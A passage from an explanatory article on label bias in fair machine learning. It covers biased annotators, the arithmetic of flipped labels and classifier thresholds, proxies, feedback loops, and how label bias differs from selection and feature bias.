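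Calculating a flip rate from the threefold ratio would also require the number of patients in each group who had low oxygen. As with health costs, the error starts as a shift in a continuous reading, so the false "normal" results cluster near the cutoff for low oxygen. Missed diagnoses probably follow a similar pattern, because mild disease is easier to overlook than severe disease. A uniform flip rate is therefore at best a rough summary.

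### Annotators

Researchers build many datasets by paying people to label posts or images. Li and colleagues describe an early example of group-dependent error, which Sap and colleagues found in 2019 in several widely used collections of tweets. Annotators were more likely to label a tweet offensive if it appeared to be in African American English, and models trained on these labels could reinforce the bias.

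The ideal label here is presumably the one a reader who knows the dialect would give. The errors are harmless posts labelled "offensive". A difference in labelling rates doesn't show how many labels are wrong, though, because the tweets might also differ in content. Uniform flips also describe these errors poorly, because the mistakes should cluster on posts with words or constructions that an outsider misreads.

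A classifier's bias does not prove that its training labels were biased. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes a toxicity classifier that flagged innocuous comments containing words such as "gay" or "muslim". Its developers improved it by adding more neutral phrases to the training data. If adding examples is enough to fix a fault, the original labels may have been correct.

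Hiring more annotators helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of mislabelling a harmless post. A majority vote among three independent annotators is wrong about 22% of the time, and among eleven about 8%. But if all eleven misread the same 30% of posts because they share a misconception about the dialect, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. Experts can be biased too. Li and colleagues cite evidence that medical providers' biases have compromised the treatment of pain.

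Labeling software can have the same problem in a more extreme form. Ceccon and colleagues warn that semi-automated labels are especially likely to reinforce spurious biases in a dataset. If a single language model labels every post and misinterprets a dialect, the error can recur throughout the data, with no disagreement between annotators to reveal it.

In image segmentation, where annotators outline an object such as a skin lesion, label errors lie together along the object's edge. Parikh and colleagues cite evidence that annotators often draw the outline too tight or too wide when contrast is low, as it can be on some skin tones. Each pixel has a yes-or-no label, so the wrong pixels can be counted as flips, but a model that treats them as independent doesn't account for the shift of the whole boundary.

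### A dataset with both labels

Bakalar and colleagues observe that fairness researchers often admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. They suggest using signal detection theory, from psychology, to infer the threshold a labeller applies to each group from the labeller's hits and false alarms. This requires a source of true labels. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), by Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders, introduced a dataset that has one.

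The dataset in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022) is a dual-label dataset, with both a biased label and a fairer one for each person. Lenders and Calders started from existing records of Portuguese secondary-school students and their exam results. The fairer label is whether the student passed. They chose it because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had the chance to prove their ability. The pass rates were also similar, at 84% for girls and 81% for boys.

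*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how 107 volunteers supplied the biased label by guessing students' results. Each volunteer saw profiles of four boys and four girls. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption, and a name that revealed the student's sex. The volunteer ranked the eight students and predicted a grade from 0 to 20 for each. Together, the volunteers covered 856 records, half of them boys'.

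Lenders and Calders expected a bias against boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazier and less mature. In an earlier pilot study, participants had given some profiles lower grades when the student was presented as a boy than when the same student was presented as a girl. Lenders and Calders also encouraged the bias in the main study. Some participants first saw three example students, two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. Others saw a chart suggesting that risk factors such as absences harmed boys' chances more than girls', and a third group saw neither.

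There are two ways to turn the answers into pass-or-fail labels. One uses the predicted grade, with 10 as the pass mark. The other uses each participant's ranking, where the top two students pass and the bottom two fail. The middle four seem to keep their real results, which would explain why this version has so few false passes.

| Error in the biased label | By predicted grade | By ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
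| Boys who passed, labelled "fail" | 79 of 346 (23%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Girls who passed, labelled "fail" | 42 of 361 (12%) | 54 of 361 (15%) |
| Boys who failed, labelled "pass" | 44 of 82 (54%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |
| Girls who failed, labelled "pass" | 56 of 67 (84%) | 17 of 67 (25%) |

Under both methods, boys who passed were about twice as likely as girls to get a false "fail", and girls who failed were more likely than boys to get a false "pass". The ranking, which Lenders used for later experiments, widens the gap in pass rates from 3.5 percentage points to nearly 18. The boys' flip rate happens to match the 30% in the hiring example, but all four flip rates are well above zero.

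Much of the error in the predicted grades also had nothing to do with bias. Participants expected 88% of the girls who passed to pass, and 84% of the girls who failed, so they could hardly tell the two groups apart. They did somewhat better with boys, expecting a pass for 77% of those who passed and 54% of those who failed, though they held boys to a higher standard. These labels mix label bias with plain inaccuracy, as most real labels probably do.

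The errors were also uneven within each sex. Under the ranking method, students who studied less than two hours a week made up 32% of the records but 59% of the false fails. Within that group, boys were only slightly more likely than girls to have a real pass turned into a fail (36% against 32%), but two-thirds of the group were boys. Part of the bias against boys therefore came from participants being too harsh on students who study little, whatever their sex. Among the remaining students, the figures were 16% for boys and 8% for girls, so sex mattered there as well. A single flip rate for each sex would reproduce the totals but miss these differences between the two study groups.

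The dataset is small, the participants came from social media and survey-exchange sites rather than from schools, and the researchers deliberately prompted some of the stereotypes. Its error rates therefore don't show how often teachers misjudge boys. Lenders also cautions that the exam results are fair only in a narrow sense, since some students may have had private tutors and others not. But the errors came from people reacting to whole profiles, so they have a structure that randomly flipped labels lack.

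## How flipped labels change what a classifier learns

A classifier fits the labels it is given, regardless of how errors got into them. For uniform flips, one can calculate exactly how the resulting decisions differ from the ideal ones, and the damage is often out of proportion to the number of wrong labels.

### A higher bar for group B

Let p be the share of group B's applicants with certain features who are qualified. At a flip rate of ν, the share with a positive label is (1 − ν) · p. Suppose that the learner has plenty of data, that group membership is one of the features, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The best rule on the observed labels then accepts these applicants when

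(1 − ν) · p > 1/2, which means p > 1/(2(1 − ν)).

With correct labels, the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. A flip rate of 20% raises it to 0.625, and 30% raises it to 0.714. At 50% the threshold reaches 1, which nobody can exceed, so the classifier rejects the whole group.

A stricter firm would shut out group B at a lower flip rate. If the firm accepts only applicants whose predicted chance of being qualified is above t, a group B applicant's true chance must be above t/(1 − ν), where ν is the flip rate. That bar reaches 1 when ν = 1 − t, so a firm that requires an 80% chance would reject everyone in group B at a flip rate of 20%.

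The number of people who lose out depends on how many fall between the old cutoff and the new one. Suppose the hiring firm sorts each group's 1,000 applicants into three bands in its files.

| Files | Applicants per group | Share qualified | Group B labelled qualified, ν = 0.2 | Group B labelled qualified, ν = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 200 | 90% | 72% | 63% |
| Good | 200 | 65% | 52% | 45.5% |
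| Weak | 600 | 15% | 12% | 10.5% |

The ideal classifier accepts everyone with a strong or good file, which is 400 people in each group, 310 of them qualified. At a flip rate of 20%, the learned classifier makes the same decisions, so the 80 wrong labels have no effect. At 30%, it rejects group B's good files and accepts only 200 people from that group. Flipping 30% of group B's positive labels therefore cuts its acceptances by 50% and lowers its true positive rate from 77.5% to 45%.

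In an early study, *Label Bias, Label Shift* (2020), Brown and Dai trained a standard classifier and several fairness-adjusted versions of it on data with flipped labels. Most held up well, and the same arithmetic may help explain why. Each person in their synthetic data had a single score, centred on 5 for positives and 2 for negatives with a standard deviation of 1, so few people were borderline. If 30% of people are positive, a flip rate of 25% raises the true probability needed for a positive prediction from 0.5 to 0.667, which lowers the true positive rate only from about 89% to 84%. Brown and Dai also tuned each classifier's cut-off after training, which could have offset some of the bias.

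Flips in group A's favour lower the threshold for accepting its applicants. If 30% of its unqualified applicants have positive labels, the classifier accepts anyone in group A whose chance of being qualified is above 0.286. In Wick and colleagues' model, where both groups have label errors, the threshold for group B would therefore be two and a half times as high as group A's.

The bar for a positive prediction moves because labels flip more often in one direction than the other. Suppose instead that group B's labels flip 30% of the time in both directions. The observed probability of a positive label is then 0.3 + 0.4 · p, where p is the probability that the ideal label is positive. This exceeds one half exactly when p does, so the bar stays where it was. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a general version of this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*.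 The most accurate classifier stays the same even if the chance of a flip varies from person to person, as long as each person's chance is below one half and doesn't depend on their ideal label.

They also tested how well simple classifiers cope with such errors, using images of handwritten sixes and sevens. A linear classifier got 98.7% of the test images right when 16% of the training labels were wrong, and 94.5% when 30% were wrong. Under the definition used in fairness research, labels are biased if this kind of error affects only one group, but this bias doesn't necessarily make a classifier hold that group to a stricter standard.

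The protection holds only for a cut-off of one half. If the firm requires a probability of at least 80% and group B's labels flip 30% of the time in both directions, no applicant from group B can qualify, because even one whose true label is certain to be positive has only a 70% chance of a positive observed label.

### The collapse point

In Blum and Stangl's setting, the features sort people into two kinds, and those the best classifier accepts are qualified with probability 1 − η, where η is its error rate. Flipping a fraction ν of group B's positive labels to negative lowers the chance that an accepted person in that group has a positive label to (1 − η)(1 − ν). The learner still finds the ideal classifier if this chance is above one half, but if it is below one half, the learner does best on the observed labels by rejecting everyone in group B.

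If the best classifier errs on 10% of people, the collapse occurs at a flip rate of 44.4%, because 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5. If it errs on 25%, the collapse occurs at 33.3%. Less informative features therefore lower the flip rate at which the collapse occurs.

The change is abrupt. In the earlier example, η is 25% and the ideal classifier accepts 300 people from group B, 225 of them qualified. At a flip rate of 33%, about 151 of the 300 have positive labels, and the classifier accepts them all. At 34%, the expected number falls to 148.5. Rejecting all 300 now produces 148.5 apparent errors, while accepting them produces 151.5, so the classifier rejects everyone, including the 225 qualified people.

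With this little data, the collapse could also come early by chance. At a flip rate of 30%, each of the 300 has a 52.5% chance of a positive label, but fewer than 150 would have one about 18% of the time. Deleting group B's positive cases can cause the same kind of collapse.

Real features rarely sort people into just two kinds, so the sudden drop is partly a product of the model. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, let the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person up to some maximum. As the flip rate rises, the classifier then stops accepting the least certain applicants first. It rejects those with a 75% chance of being qualified once the flip rate passes 33.3%, those with a 90% chance at 44.4%, and those who are certainly qualified at 50%. The same happens with the three bands of files, where the classifier starts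 rejecting group B's good files at a flip rate of about 23% and its strong files at 44.4%.

### What happens to the ranking

Uniform flips preserve the order within group B, so a firm that fixes the number of hires from each group in advance would pick the same people from group B as it would with ideal labels. Sharma and Deshpande show that the order also stays the same in another common model of biased data, where a group's base rate shifts.

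A learner with limited data will make some ranking mistakes, and flips magnify them slightly. Fogliato and colleagues applied a measure of ranking to COMPAS that here is the chance that a qualified applicant outranks an unqualified one. Under Menon and colleagues' formulas, with group B's base rate of 40% and flip rate of 30%, any shortfall from the best possible ranking on this measure is 1.2 times as large on the ideal labels as on the observed ones. A ranking that falls 5 percentage points short on the observed labels therefore falls 6 points short on the ideal ones.

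Flipped labels can shut out group B even without a fixed cutoff if the firm ranks both groups in a single list. Suppose it fills 400 places from the top of that list. With ideal labels, it would take the 200 strong files from each group, and 360 of its hires would be qualified. With a flip rate of 30%, group B's strong files have an observed probability of 63%, just below the 65% of group A's good files. The firm would then fill all 400 places from group A, and only 310 of the hires would be qualified.

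Flipping borderline labels can change the ranking of applicants even within group B. Menon and colleagues study errors that become more common as cases get harder to judge, a pattern they consider reasonable to expect from human annotators. They prove that such errors preserve the ranking under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a positive label flipping, minus the chance of a negative label flipping, never increases as applicants get stronger.

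Some borderline bias meets that condition. For example, if a labeller halves the odds, the flip rate among qualified applicants falls steadily as their chance of being qualified rises, from 47% at a 10% chance to 1% at a 99% chance.

Flipped labels can reverse the ranking of applicants within a group if the flip rate rises sharply as the true chance of being qualified increases. Suppose group B applicants with a 40% chance of being qualified take a written exam that wrongly fails 5% of the qualified ones. Those with a 60% chance go to an interview, where a biased panel wrongly fails half of the qualified ones. The observed probabilities are 38% and 30%, respectively, so the weaker applicants rank higher. As in the earlier example of the district where all the errors occurred, a separate cut-off for group B wouldn't fix this.

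### Removing group membership from the features

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier without data on applicants' groups. It then has to make the same prediction for all applicants with the same features, whichever group they belong to.

For people with features x, let p(x) now be the share of both groups together who are qualified, and let b(x) be the share of those qualified people who belong to group B. Only group B's labels flip, so a share ν · b(x) of the qualified people lose their positive label. The observed probability is therefore

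p(x) · (1 − ν · b(x)),

and the classifier accepts when p(x) exceeds 1/(2(1 − ν · b(x))). The next table shows the bar at a flip rate of 30%.

| Share of qualified people with these features who are in group B | Chance of being qualified needed for acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 58.8% |
| 80% | 65.8% |
| 95% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 71.4% |

If the features carry no information about group and the groups are the same size, b(x) is 50% everywhere and the bar is 58.8% for both groups. This removes the harm in the three-band example, because good files have an observed probability of 0.65 × 0.85 = 55% and the classifier accepts them from both groups. But it would reject all applicants whose true chance of being qualified is 55%. If group were among its inputs, it would accept those from group A and reject those from group B, so leaving group out spreads some of the harm to group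 A.

A strong proxy for group brings the original harm back. Suppose the files also record an applicant's district, which has nothing to do with qualifications, and 95% of each group lives in its own district. Good files from group B's district have an observed probability of 46.5%, so the classifier rejects them. It therefore rejects 190 of group B's 200 applicants with good files, along with the 10 from group A who live in that district. It accepts 210 people from group B and 390 from group A, which is hardly better than the 200 and 400 it accepted when group was one of its inputs. If only 70% of each group lived in its own district, the classifier would accept good files from both districts. Ceccon and colleagues have measured the effect of proxies in experiments.

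Dropping the group attribute protects a small minority better than a large one, given equally good proxies. If group B makes up only a tenth of the qualified applicants, b(x) is 10% without proxies, and the bar is 51.5%. The 95% district proxy raises b(x) to 68% in group B's district and the bar to about 63%.

Modern text models make proxies hard to avoid. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as the ideal labels. They then added a random amount to each man's score and subtracted a random amount from each woman's, varying the average amount from 0 to 2.5 points. They left gender out of the features but included embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise the applicants' essays, letters,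 transcripts and résumés. Given only the embeddings for one man and one woman, a model identified which was which 99.6% of the time.

Isley and colleagues derive a formula for scores that is similar to the one for flipped labels. The bias a model learns from its labels equals the average gap added to the labels, multiplied by the change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when someone swaps the gender cues in the file. Here the swap changed that probability by 91 percentage points, so the model learned about nine-tenths of the bias. With the largest bias, a gap of 5 points, women's share of the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero, and the average true score of those admitted also fell.

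Editing out names, pronouns and other obvious cues was of limited help, as a model could still tell men from women 81% of the time. Isley and colleagues did better by keeping only the 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of recommendations. Swapping gender cues then made virtually no difference to the predictions, and women's share of the admitted class stayed stable even under heavy bias.

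That result comes from one programme with artificial bias. Relevant features can also be proxies. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it, labels biased against women will lead a model to give it too little weight. Swapping the names and pronouns in a file wouldn't reveal this.

Dropping the group attribute is safest when the ideal label is independent of group given the features, because group membership then adds no useful information. When it does, as it can for certain medical risks, dropping it makes the classifier less accurate for both groups. Blum and Stangl allow the best rule to differ between groups for this reason, and they point out that if one rule suited everyone, the firm could learn it from group A's correct labels alone. Applying a lower cut-off to group B would exactly undo uniform flips, but a firm that no longer records group membership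 can't do this.

### When an extra feature makes decisions worse

In the hiring example, using the district as a feature improves predictions of the observed label but makes decisions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, shows how general this problem is. They challenge the common advice to give a model every available feature on the grounds that useless ones do no harm.

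They compare two models trained on the observed label, one with an extra feature and one without it. In the cases they analyse, leaving the feature out improves predictions of the ideal label if, once the other features are known, the feature is positively correlated with one label and negatively with the other. Leaving it out also helps if it adds no further information about the ideal label, as with the district.

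The main example is the use of neighbourhood to predict crime. Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood can predict more future arrests but less offending, as a small invented case shows. Suppose people commit ten offences each on average, wherever they live, and the police detect 40% of offences in one neighbourhood and 20% in another. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, have four past arrests each. The one from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed about 10 offences and the other about 20. If each person's future offending falls halfway between their own past offending and the average, they will commit 10 and 15 offences, leading to 4 and 3 arrests. A model trained on arrests would correctly use neighbourhood to predict arrests, but it would rank the two people the wrong way round for offending.

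Adding a feature can make predictions of the ideal label worse even when the feature is informative about that label. This happens whenever the feature's relationships with the ideal and observed labels have opposite signs, but it can also happen when the signs match. The error formula in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* implies that a feature that enters the model linearly increases the squared error unless, given the other features, it varies with the ideal label at least half as strongly as with the observed label. In the paper's simulated example, policing affects arrests with a strength of 0.4. By the same formula, adding neighbourhood makes predictions of behaviour worse until neighbourhood's own effect on behaviour reaches about 0.38.

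The problem is specific to label bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if the observed label equals the ideal label plus noise unrelated to the features, adding a feature never makes the best available predictions worse on average.

The first of two applications used 25,918 felony cases from an American county, with real re-arrests but simulated offending. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved predictions of offending if people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, leaving it out made the predictions worse. The arrest data can't show which is true, so this application illustrates the problem but doesn't show that real risk scores have it.

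The health-care application is stronger evidence, because the data include a measure of illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' patient records. They trained one model to predict costs from all 150 features and another from only the 128 that described current health, omitting past costs and demographics. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried and also selected more Black patients. Both models learned from the same biased label, so the improvement came entirely from removing features.

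### When decisions become the next model's labels

A firm that replaces its recruiters with a classifier may later train a new classifier on the old one's decisions. Whether the bias grows depends on how the firm turns predictions into labels.

The table shows the share of group B with a positive label, using the same three bands and a flip rate of 30% in the recruiters' original labels. We assume that each round brings the same mix of applicants, that the classifier knows each applicant's group and has enough data to learn the observed probabilities exactly, and that nobody checks who was really qualified.

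| How the firm produces new labels | Original labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It records the classifier's yes-or-no decisions | 28% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It does the same, but recruiters then overturn 30% of group B's acceptances | 28% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| It draws each label at random, using the classifier's probabilities | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| It does the same, but recruiters then overturn 30% of group B's positive labels | 28% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 9.6% |

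In the first row, the classifier accepts only the strong files from group B, and the firm records everyone else in the group as unqualified. The next classifier learns the same rule, so the bias grows once and then stops. Group A's rate stays at 40%, and the gap between the groups widens from 12 to 20 percentage points. Of group B's 400 qualified applicants, 220 now have negative labels, up from 120. The new classifier would score 100% accuracy on a test against those labels.

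Drawing labels at random keeps the original rate because it preserves the classifier's uncertainty. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image classification and language modelling. Models that behaved more like random sampling tended to be more stable under retraining and better calibrated, meaning that their predicted rates were closer to the rates in their data. A hiring firm is unlikely to accept applicants at random, though, so the first two rows are more realistic for yes-or-no decisions.

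The bias keeps compounding only in the last row. Sharma and Deshpande analyse this kind of repetition, in which the same flips hit the labels t times and the ideal probability shrinks to (1 − ν)^t · p. At a flip rate of 30%, the probability for an applicant who is certainly qualified falls below one half after two rounds, since 0.7² is 0.49. At a flip rate of 10%, this takes seven rounds. The bias in the second row doesn't compound, because the classifier accepts everyone with strong files again in each round, as long as the recruiters overturn fewer than half of those acceptances.

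Veprikov (2024) models such loops more generally in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems*. The paper treats the cycle of data collection, training and prediction as one dynamical system and derives where the data end up under positive and negative feedback.

New evidence could only partly interrupt the loop. In the first row, a firm that tracked its new employees would discover the 20 unqualified people it hired from group B, but not the 220 qualified ones it rejected.

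## How label bias differs from bias in the inputs

Training data can mislead a classifier even when every label is correct, because the inputs can be biased. In selection bias, a person's chance of being in the data depends on their group, their label or both. For example, a firm's files might omit many of group B's qualified applicants. In feature measurement bias, a feature is less accurate or less favourable for one group than for the other. The files might, for instance, show test scores for group B that are lower than the real ones.

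### Where authors draw the line

These terms have no settled definitions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) treats "label bias" and "feature bias" as two kinds of measurement error and discusses "sample bias" separately. According to *FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023), people who speak of biased data often mean skewed selection or missing features and values, and have paid less attention to biased labels.

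Some sources use "input" more broadly or in a different sense. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (Chomiak and Miktus, 2021) applies "input data bias" to all flawed training data, including the health-spending label that made Black patients appear to need less care. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) uses "inputs" for the candidate predictors that designers choose to give an algorithm, as opposed to the outcome they want it to predict. The survey *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) uses "input" for what a user or another process feeds into a running system, and "output" for the values or labels it returns.

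Chomiak and Miktus's broad category also includes photo collections with too few dark-skinned women. Adding more photos of them could fix those collections, but the spending label would still be biased with more spending records.

### Deleting applicants instead of mislabelling them

Suppose the recruiters judged everyone correctly, but a clerk then lost a random 120 of the 400 files for group B's qualified applicants. That would leave group B with 280 positive and 600 negative files, a base rate of 31.8%. When the recruiters mislabelled the same 120 people, the base rate was 28%.

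To see what a classifier learns from the remaining files, let k₁ be the share of a group's positives that stay in the data and k₀ the share of its negatives. Among people with the same features, a share p has a positive ideal label. The data therefore keep k₁ · p positives for every k₀ · (1 − p) negatives, and the observed probability q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = δ · p/(1 − p), where δ = k₁/k₀.

Favier and colleagues prove this rule assuming that a person's chance of staying in the data depends only on group and label. Selection therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant, whereas uniform flips make the observed probability a linear function of the true one. If the clerk had lost group B's files without regard to their labels, δ would be 1, and the learner would have less data on group B but the correct odds.

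In the example, δ is 0.7. The classifier accepts an applicant when δ · p/(1 − p) is above 1, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + δ), or 0.588. With 30% of the labels flipped, the threshold was 0.714. The next table applies both faults to the three bands of files.

| Group B's files | Share qualified | Share labelled qualified, 30% of positives deleted | Share labelled qualified, 30% of positives flipped |
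| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| Good | 65% | 57% | 45.5% |
| Weak | 15% | 11% | 10.5% |

After the deletions, the classifier still accepts the good files and makes the same decisions as the ideal classifier, but the flips cause it to reject 200 people with good files.

In group B, 130 qualified and 70 unqualified applicants have good files, so positive labels outnumber negative ones by 60. Deleting a positive record reduces that margin by one, while flipping its label reduces it by two, because a flip removes a positive and adds a negative. The classifier therefore rejects group B applicants with good files once more than 46% of the positives are deleted or more than 23% are flipped. The same two-to-one ratio holds for any set of features where most people are qualified.

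Deletion also leaves the clearest cases unaffected. If everyone with certain features is qualified, every remaining file with those features has a positive label. Even if the clerk lost the files of 90% of group B's qualified applicants, the classifier would accept anyone in the group whose true chance of being qualified was above 91%. If their labels were flipped to negative instead, it would reject the whole group.

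Blum and Stangl make a similar point about this kind of deletion, which they call "under-representation bias". If the features fully determine who is qualified, a learner with enough data finds the ideal classifier as long as some positives remain. If the best classifier instead errs on 25% of people, the learner rejects all of group B once more than two-thirds of the group's positives are missing. Flipping more than one-third of them to negative has the same effect. Ceccon and colleagues also found in experiments that label bias affected fairness more than under-representation did.

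Unlike flipping, deletion changes the mix of people in the files. Strong applicants make up 20% of group B, but only 146 of its 880 surviving files, or 17%. The ideal classifier, which accepts strong and good files, would accept 35% of group B's surviving files and 40% of group A's. An auditor who checked demographic parity on these files would fault this classifier, even though it treats the real applicants equally. On the flipped files, the same classifier accepts 40% of each group.

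Whether label bias can be distinguished from selection bias in the data depends on what we assume about the ideal labels. If the ideal labels are independent of group given the features, flips make one group's probability of a positive label a linear function of the other's, while selection keeps the ratio of their odds constant across feature values. Favier and colleagues illustrate the second pattern with a dataset in which women's odds of a positive label are two-thirds of men's at both education levels. Among people with master's degrees, 30 of 70 men and 10 of 30 women have positive labels. Among those with doctorates, 10 of 20 men and 20 of 50 women do.

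But the women's rates also fall almost on a straight line, at 78% and 80% of the men's. These samples are too small to distinguish the two patterns, which differ clearly only where a positive label is nearly certain, as with the strong files in the table. If we assume only that the groups have equal base rates, some pattern of selection fits any dataset, so the data can never rule selection out.

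### Wrong features and correct labels

In Adriaensen and colleagues' example of feature measurement bias, an employer judges job stability by the number of days worked in the past three years. The count may be accurate, but it understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.

If the labels are correct, a learner can often compensate for such a feature. Suppose the firm uses only a test score. An applicant whose true score is 60 has a 50% chance of being qualified, and each extra point adds 2 percentage points. The firm records group B's scores ten points too low. A learner that is given each applicant's group learns that half of group B's applicants with a recorded score of 50 are qualified. It therefore sets a cut-off of 50 for group B and 60 for group A, which gives the ideal decisions.

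A learner that isn't given the applicants' group has to use the same cut-off for both groups. If both groups are equally common at every recorded score, that cut-off is 55. The learner then accepts some applicants from group A who have only a 40% chance of being qualified, and rejects some from group B who have an almost 60% chance.

Now suppose that the scores are accurate but 30% of group B's qualified applicants have negative labels. Only 35% of group B's applicants who scored 60 then have positive labels, so the learner that knows the group raises group B's cut-off to about 71. Knowing the group helps the learner correct for biased scores, but it also causes the learner to reproduce the bias in the labels.

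Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this reasoning to drug crime. Police in the United States are more likely to arrest members of minorities for drug offences than white people who commit the same offences. If a black defendant and a white defendant have made the same number of drug sales, the black defendant will probably have more arrests and appear more dangerous. If the labels are accurate, a model that includes race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for black defendants.

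Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar case in college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race, only an algorithm with access to race can detect that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest. They add that antidiscrimination law often seeks to prevent decision-makers from considering race, though how the law applies here isn't clear. Giving the algorithm access to race may therefore not be an option in practice.

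The remedy also works only if the features have the same error in use as in training. If the firm corrects its scoring system but keeps the old model, the cut-off of 50 becomes too lenient, and the firm accepts people from group B who have a 30% chance of being qualified.

Noise is harder to correct than a uniform shortfall. Suppose that half of group B's files were placed in the strong, good or weak band at random, in proportion to the sizes of the bands, while the labels stayed correct. Qualified applicants would then make up 65% of the strong band, 52.5% of the good band and 27.5% of the weak band. A classifier that accepts anyone with a chance of being qualified above 50% would still take 400 people from group B, but only 235 of them would be qualified, down from 310. A firm that required a 70% chance would accept group A's strong files and nobody from group B. Changing the cut-off can't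 recover the lost information, so the firm would need better features.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", partly because feature bias is easier to handle when the labels are right. Their argument is sound for features that systematically understate a group, if the model has enough data and is allowed to use group membership. It doesn't cover noisy features, which can exclude a group as thoroughly as flipped labels can.

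They also accept that some labels are better than others. A missed payment is exactly the event a lender wants to predict. Arrests for violent crime may be less biased than drug arrests, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

### Where the distinction blurs

Label bias does not always make observed probabilities a straight-line function of the true ones. Jiang and Nachum's well-meaning labeller, when biased against demographic parity, multiplies all of a group's odds by a constant, as selection does. A labeller who halves group B's odds therefore produces exactly the same observed probabilities as a clerk who loses the files of half the group's qualified applicants. The two cases differ in the number and mix of files, since the labeller leaves all 1,000 and the clerk leaves 800.

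Errors in features can have the same effect as selection. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) defines feature measurement error by its effect on the likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is among qualified people divided by how common it is among unqualified people. In its model, the estimated ratio for group B is too low by some factor at every score. If that factor is constant and the estimated base rate is right, group B's estimated odds of being qualified shrink by the same factor at every score.

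Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that this could happen when scores are systematically too low, but a uniform shortfall seems to have the opposite effect. When a recorded 50 stands for a real 60, it is stronger evidence that the person is qualified than an accurate 50 would be, so the likelihood ratio at that score goes up. Their model fits better if the errors mainly affect qualified people.

The same problem can also count as selection bias or label bias, depending on how the dataset treats it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) points out that researchers have modelled the use of arrests in place of offences in both ways. A dataset has selection bias if it leaves out offenders whom the police never caught, and label bias if it includes them as law-abiding people.

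Favier and colleagues' example of selection bias, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, has the same ambiguity. The Dutch tax administration used a system to choose which childcare benefit recipients to audit, and falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. People without Dutch nationality suffered disproportionately. The system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence. Favier and colleagues infer that fraud by Dutch nationals was under-represented in the data. But if the data recorded unreported Dutch fraudsters as honest claimants, that would be label bias.

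A single process can also distort both features and labels. In Adriaensen and colleagues' example of historical bias, discrimination limits a group's job opportunities and lowers its members' incomes, and the lower incomes lead to more loan defaults. As before, the default labels count as biased only if the ideal label describes a world without that history.

When one person produces both the features and the labels, errors in one can hide errors in the other. Suppose a recruiter scores group B's tests ten points too low and also labels 30% of its qualified applicants as unqualified. Group B applicants with a recorded score of 60 really scored 70, so 70% of them are qualified, but only 49% have positive labels. In group A, 50% of applicants with a score of 60 have positive labels. A learner would see almost no difference between the groups and use nearly the same cut-off for both, although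 group B applicants would need a real score of about 71 to pass, compared with 60 for group A.

### When decisions determine whose outcomes are known

A firm could use job performance as the label instead of its recruiters' verdicts, but it would then have labels only for the people it hired. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It also affects colleges, which see grades only for the students they admit, and banks, which see repayments only from the borrowers they accept. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss the problem under label bias, but it is a kind of selection bias if the firm trains only on its employees and measures their performance correctly.

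One might expect a model trained on a prejudiced manager's hires to inherit the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that the opposite can happen. In their model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more favourable the trained model becomes towards that group. They call this "bias reversal". It requires three conditions:

- The data contain outcomes only for the people whom the decision-maker selected.
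- The decision-maker sets a different bar for one group, as if selecting its members had an extra cost or benefit.
- The decision-maker uses relevant information that the data lack, such as an impression from an interview.

Suppose many applicants from both groups have identical files. The interview divides each group into five equal parts, whose members have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance of performing well, so the average is 50% in both groups. The manager hires anyone from group A with a chance of at least 50%, but requires at least 70% from group B. Group A hires then perform well 70% of the time, the average of 90%, 70% and 50%, while group B hires perform well 80% of the time.

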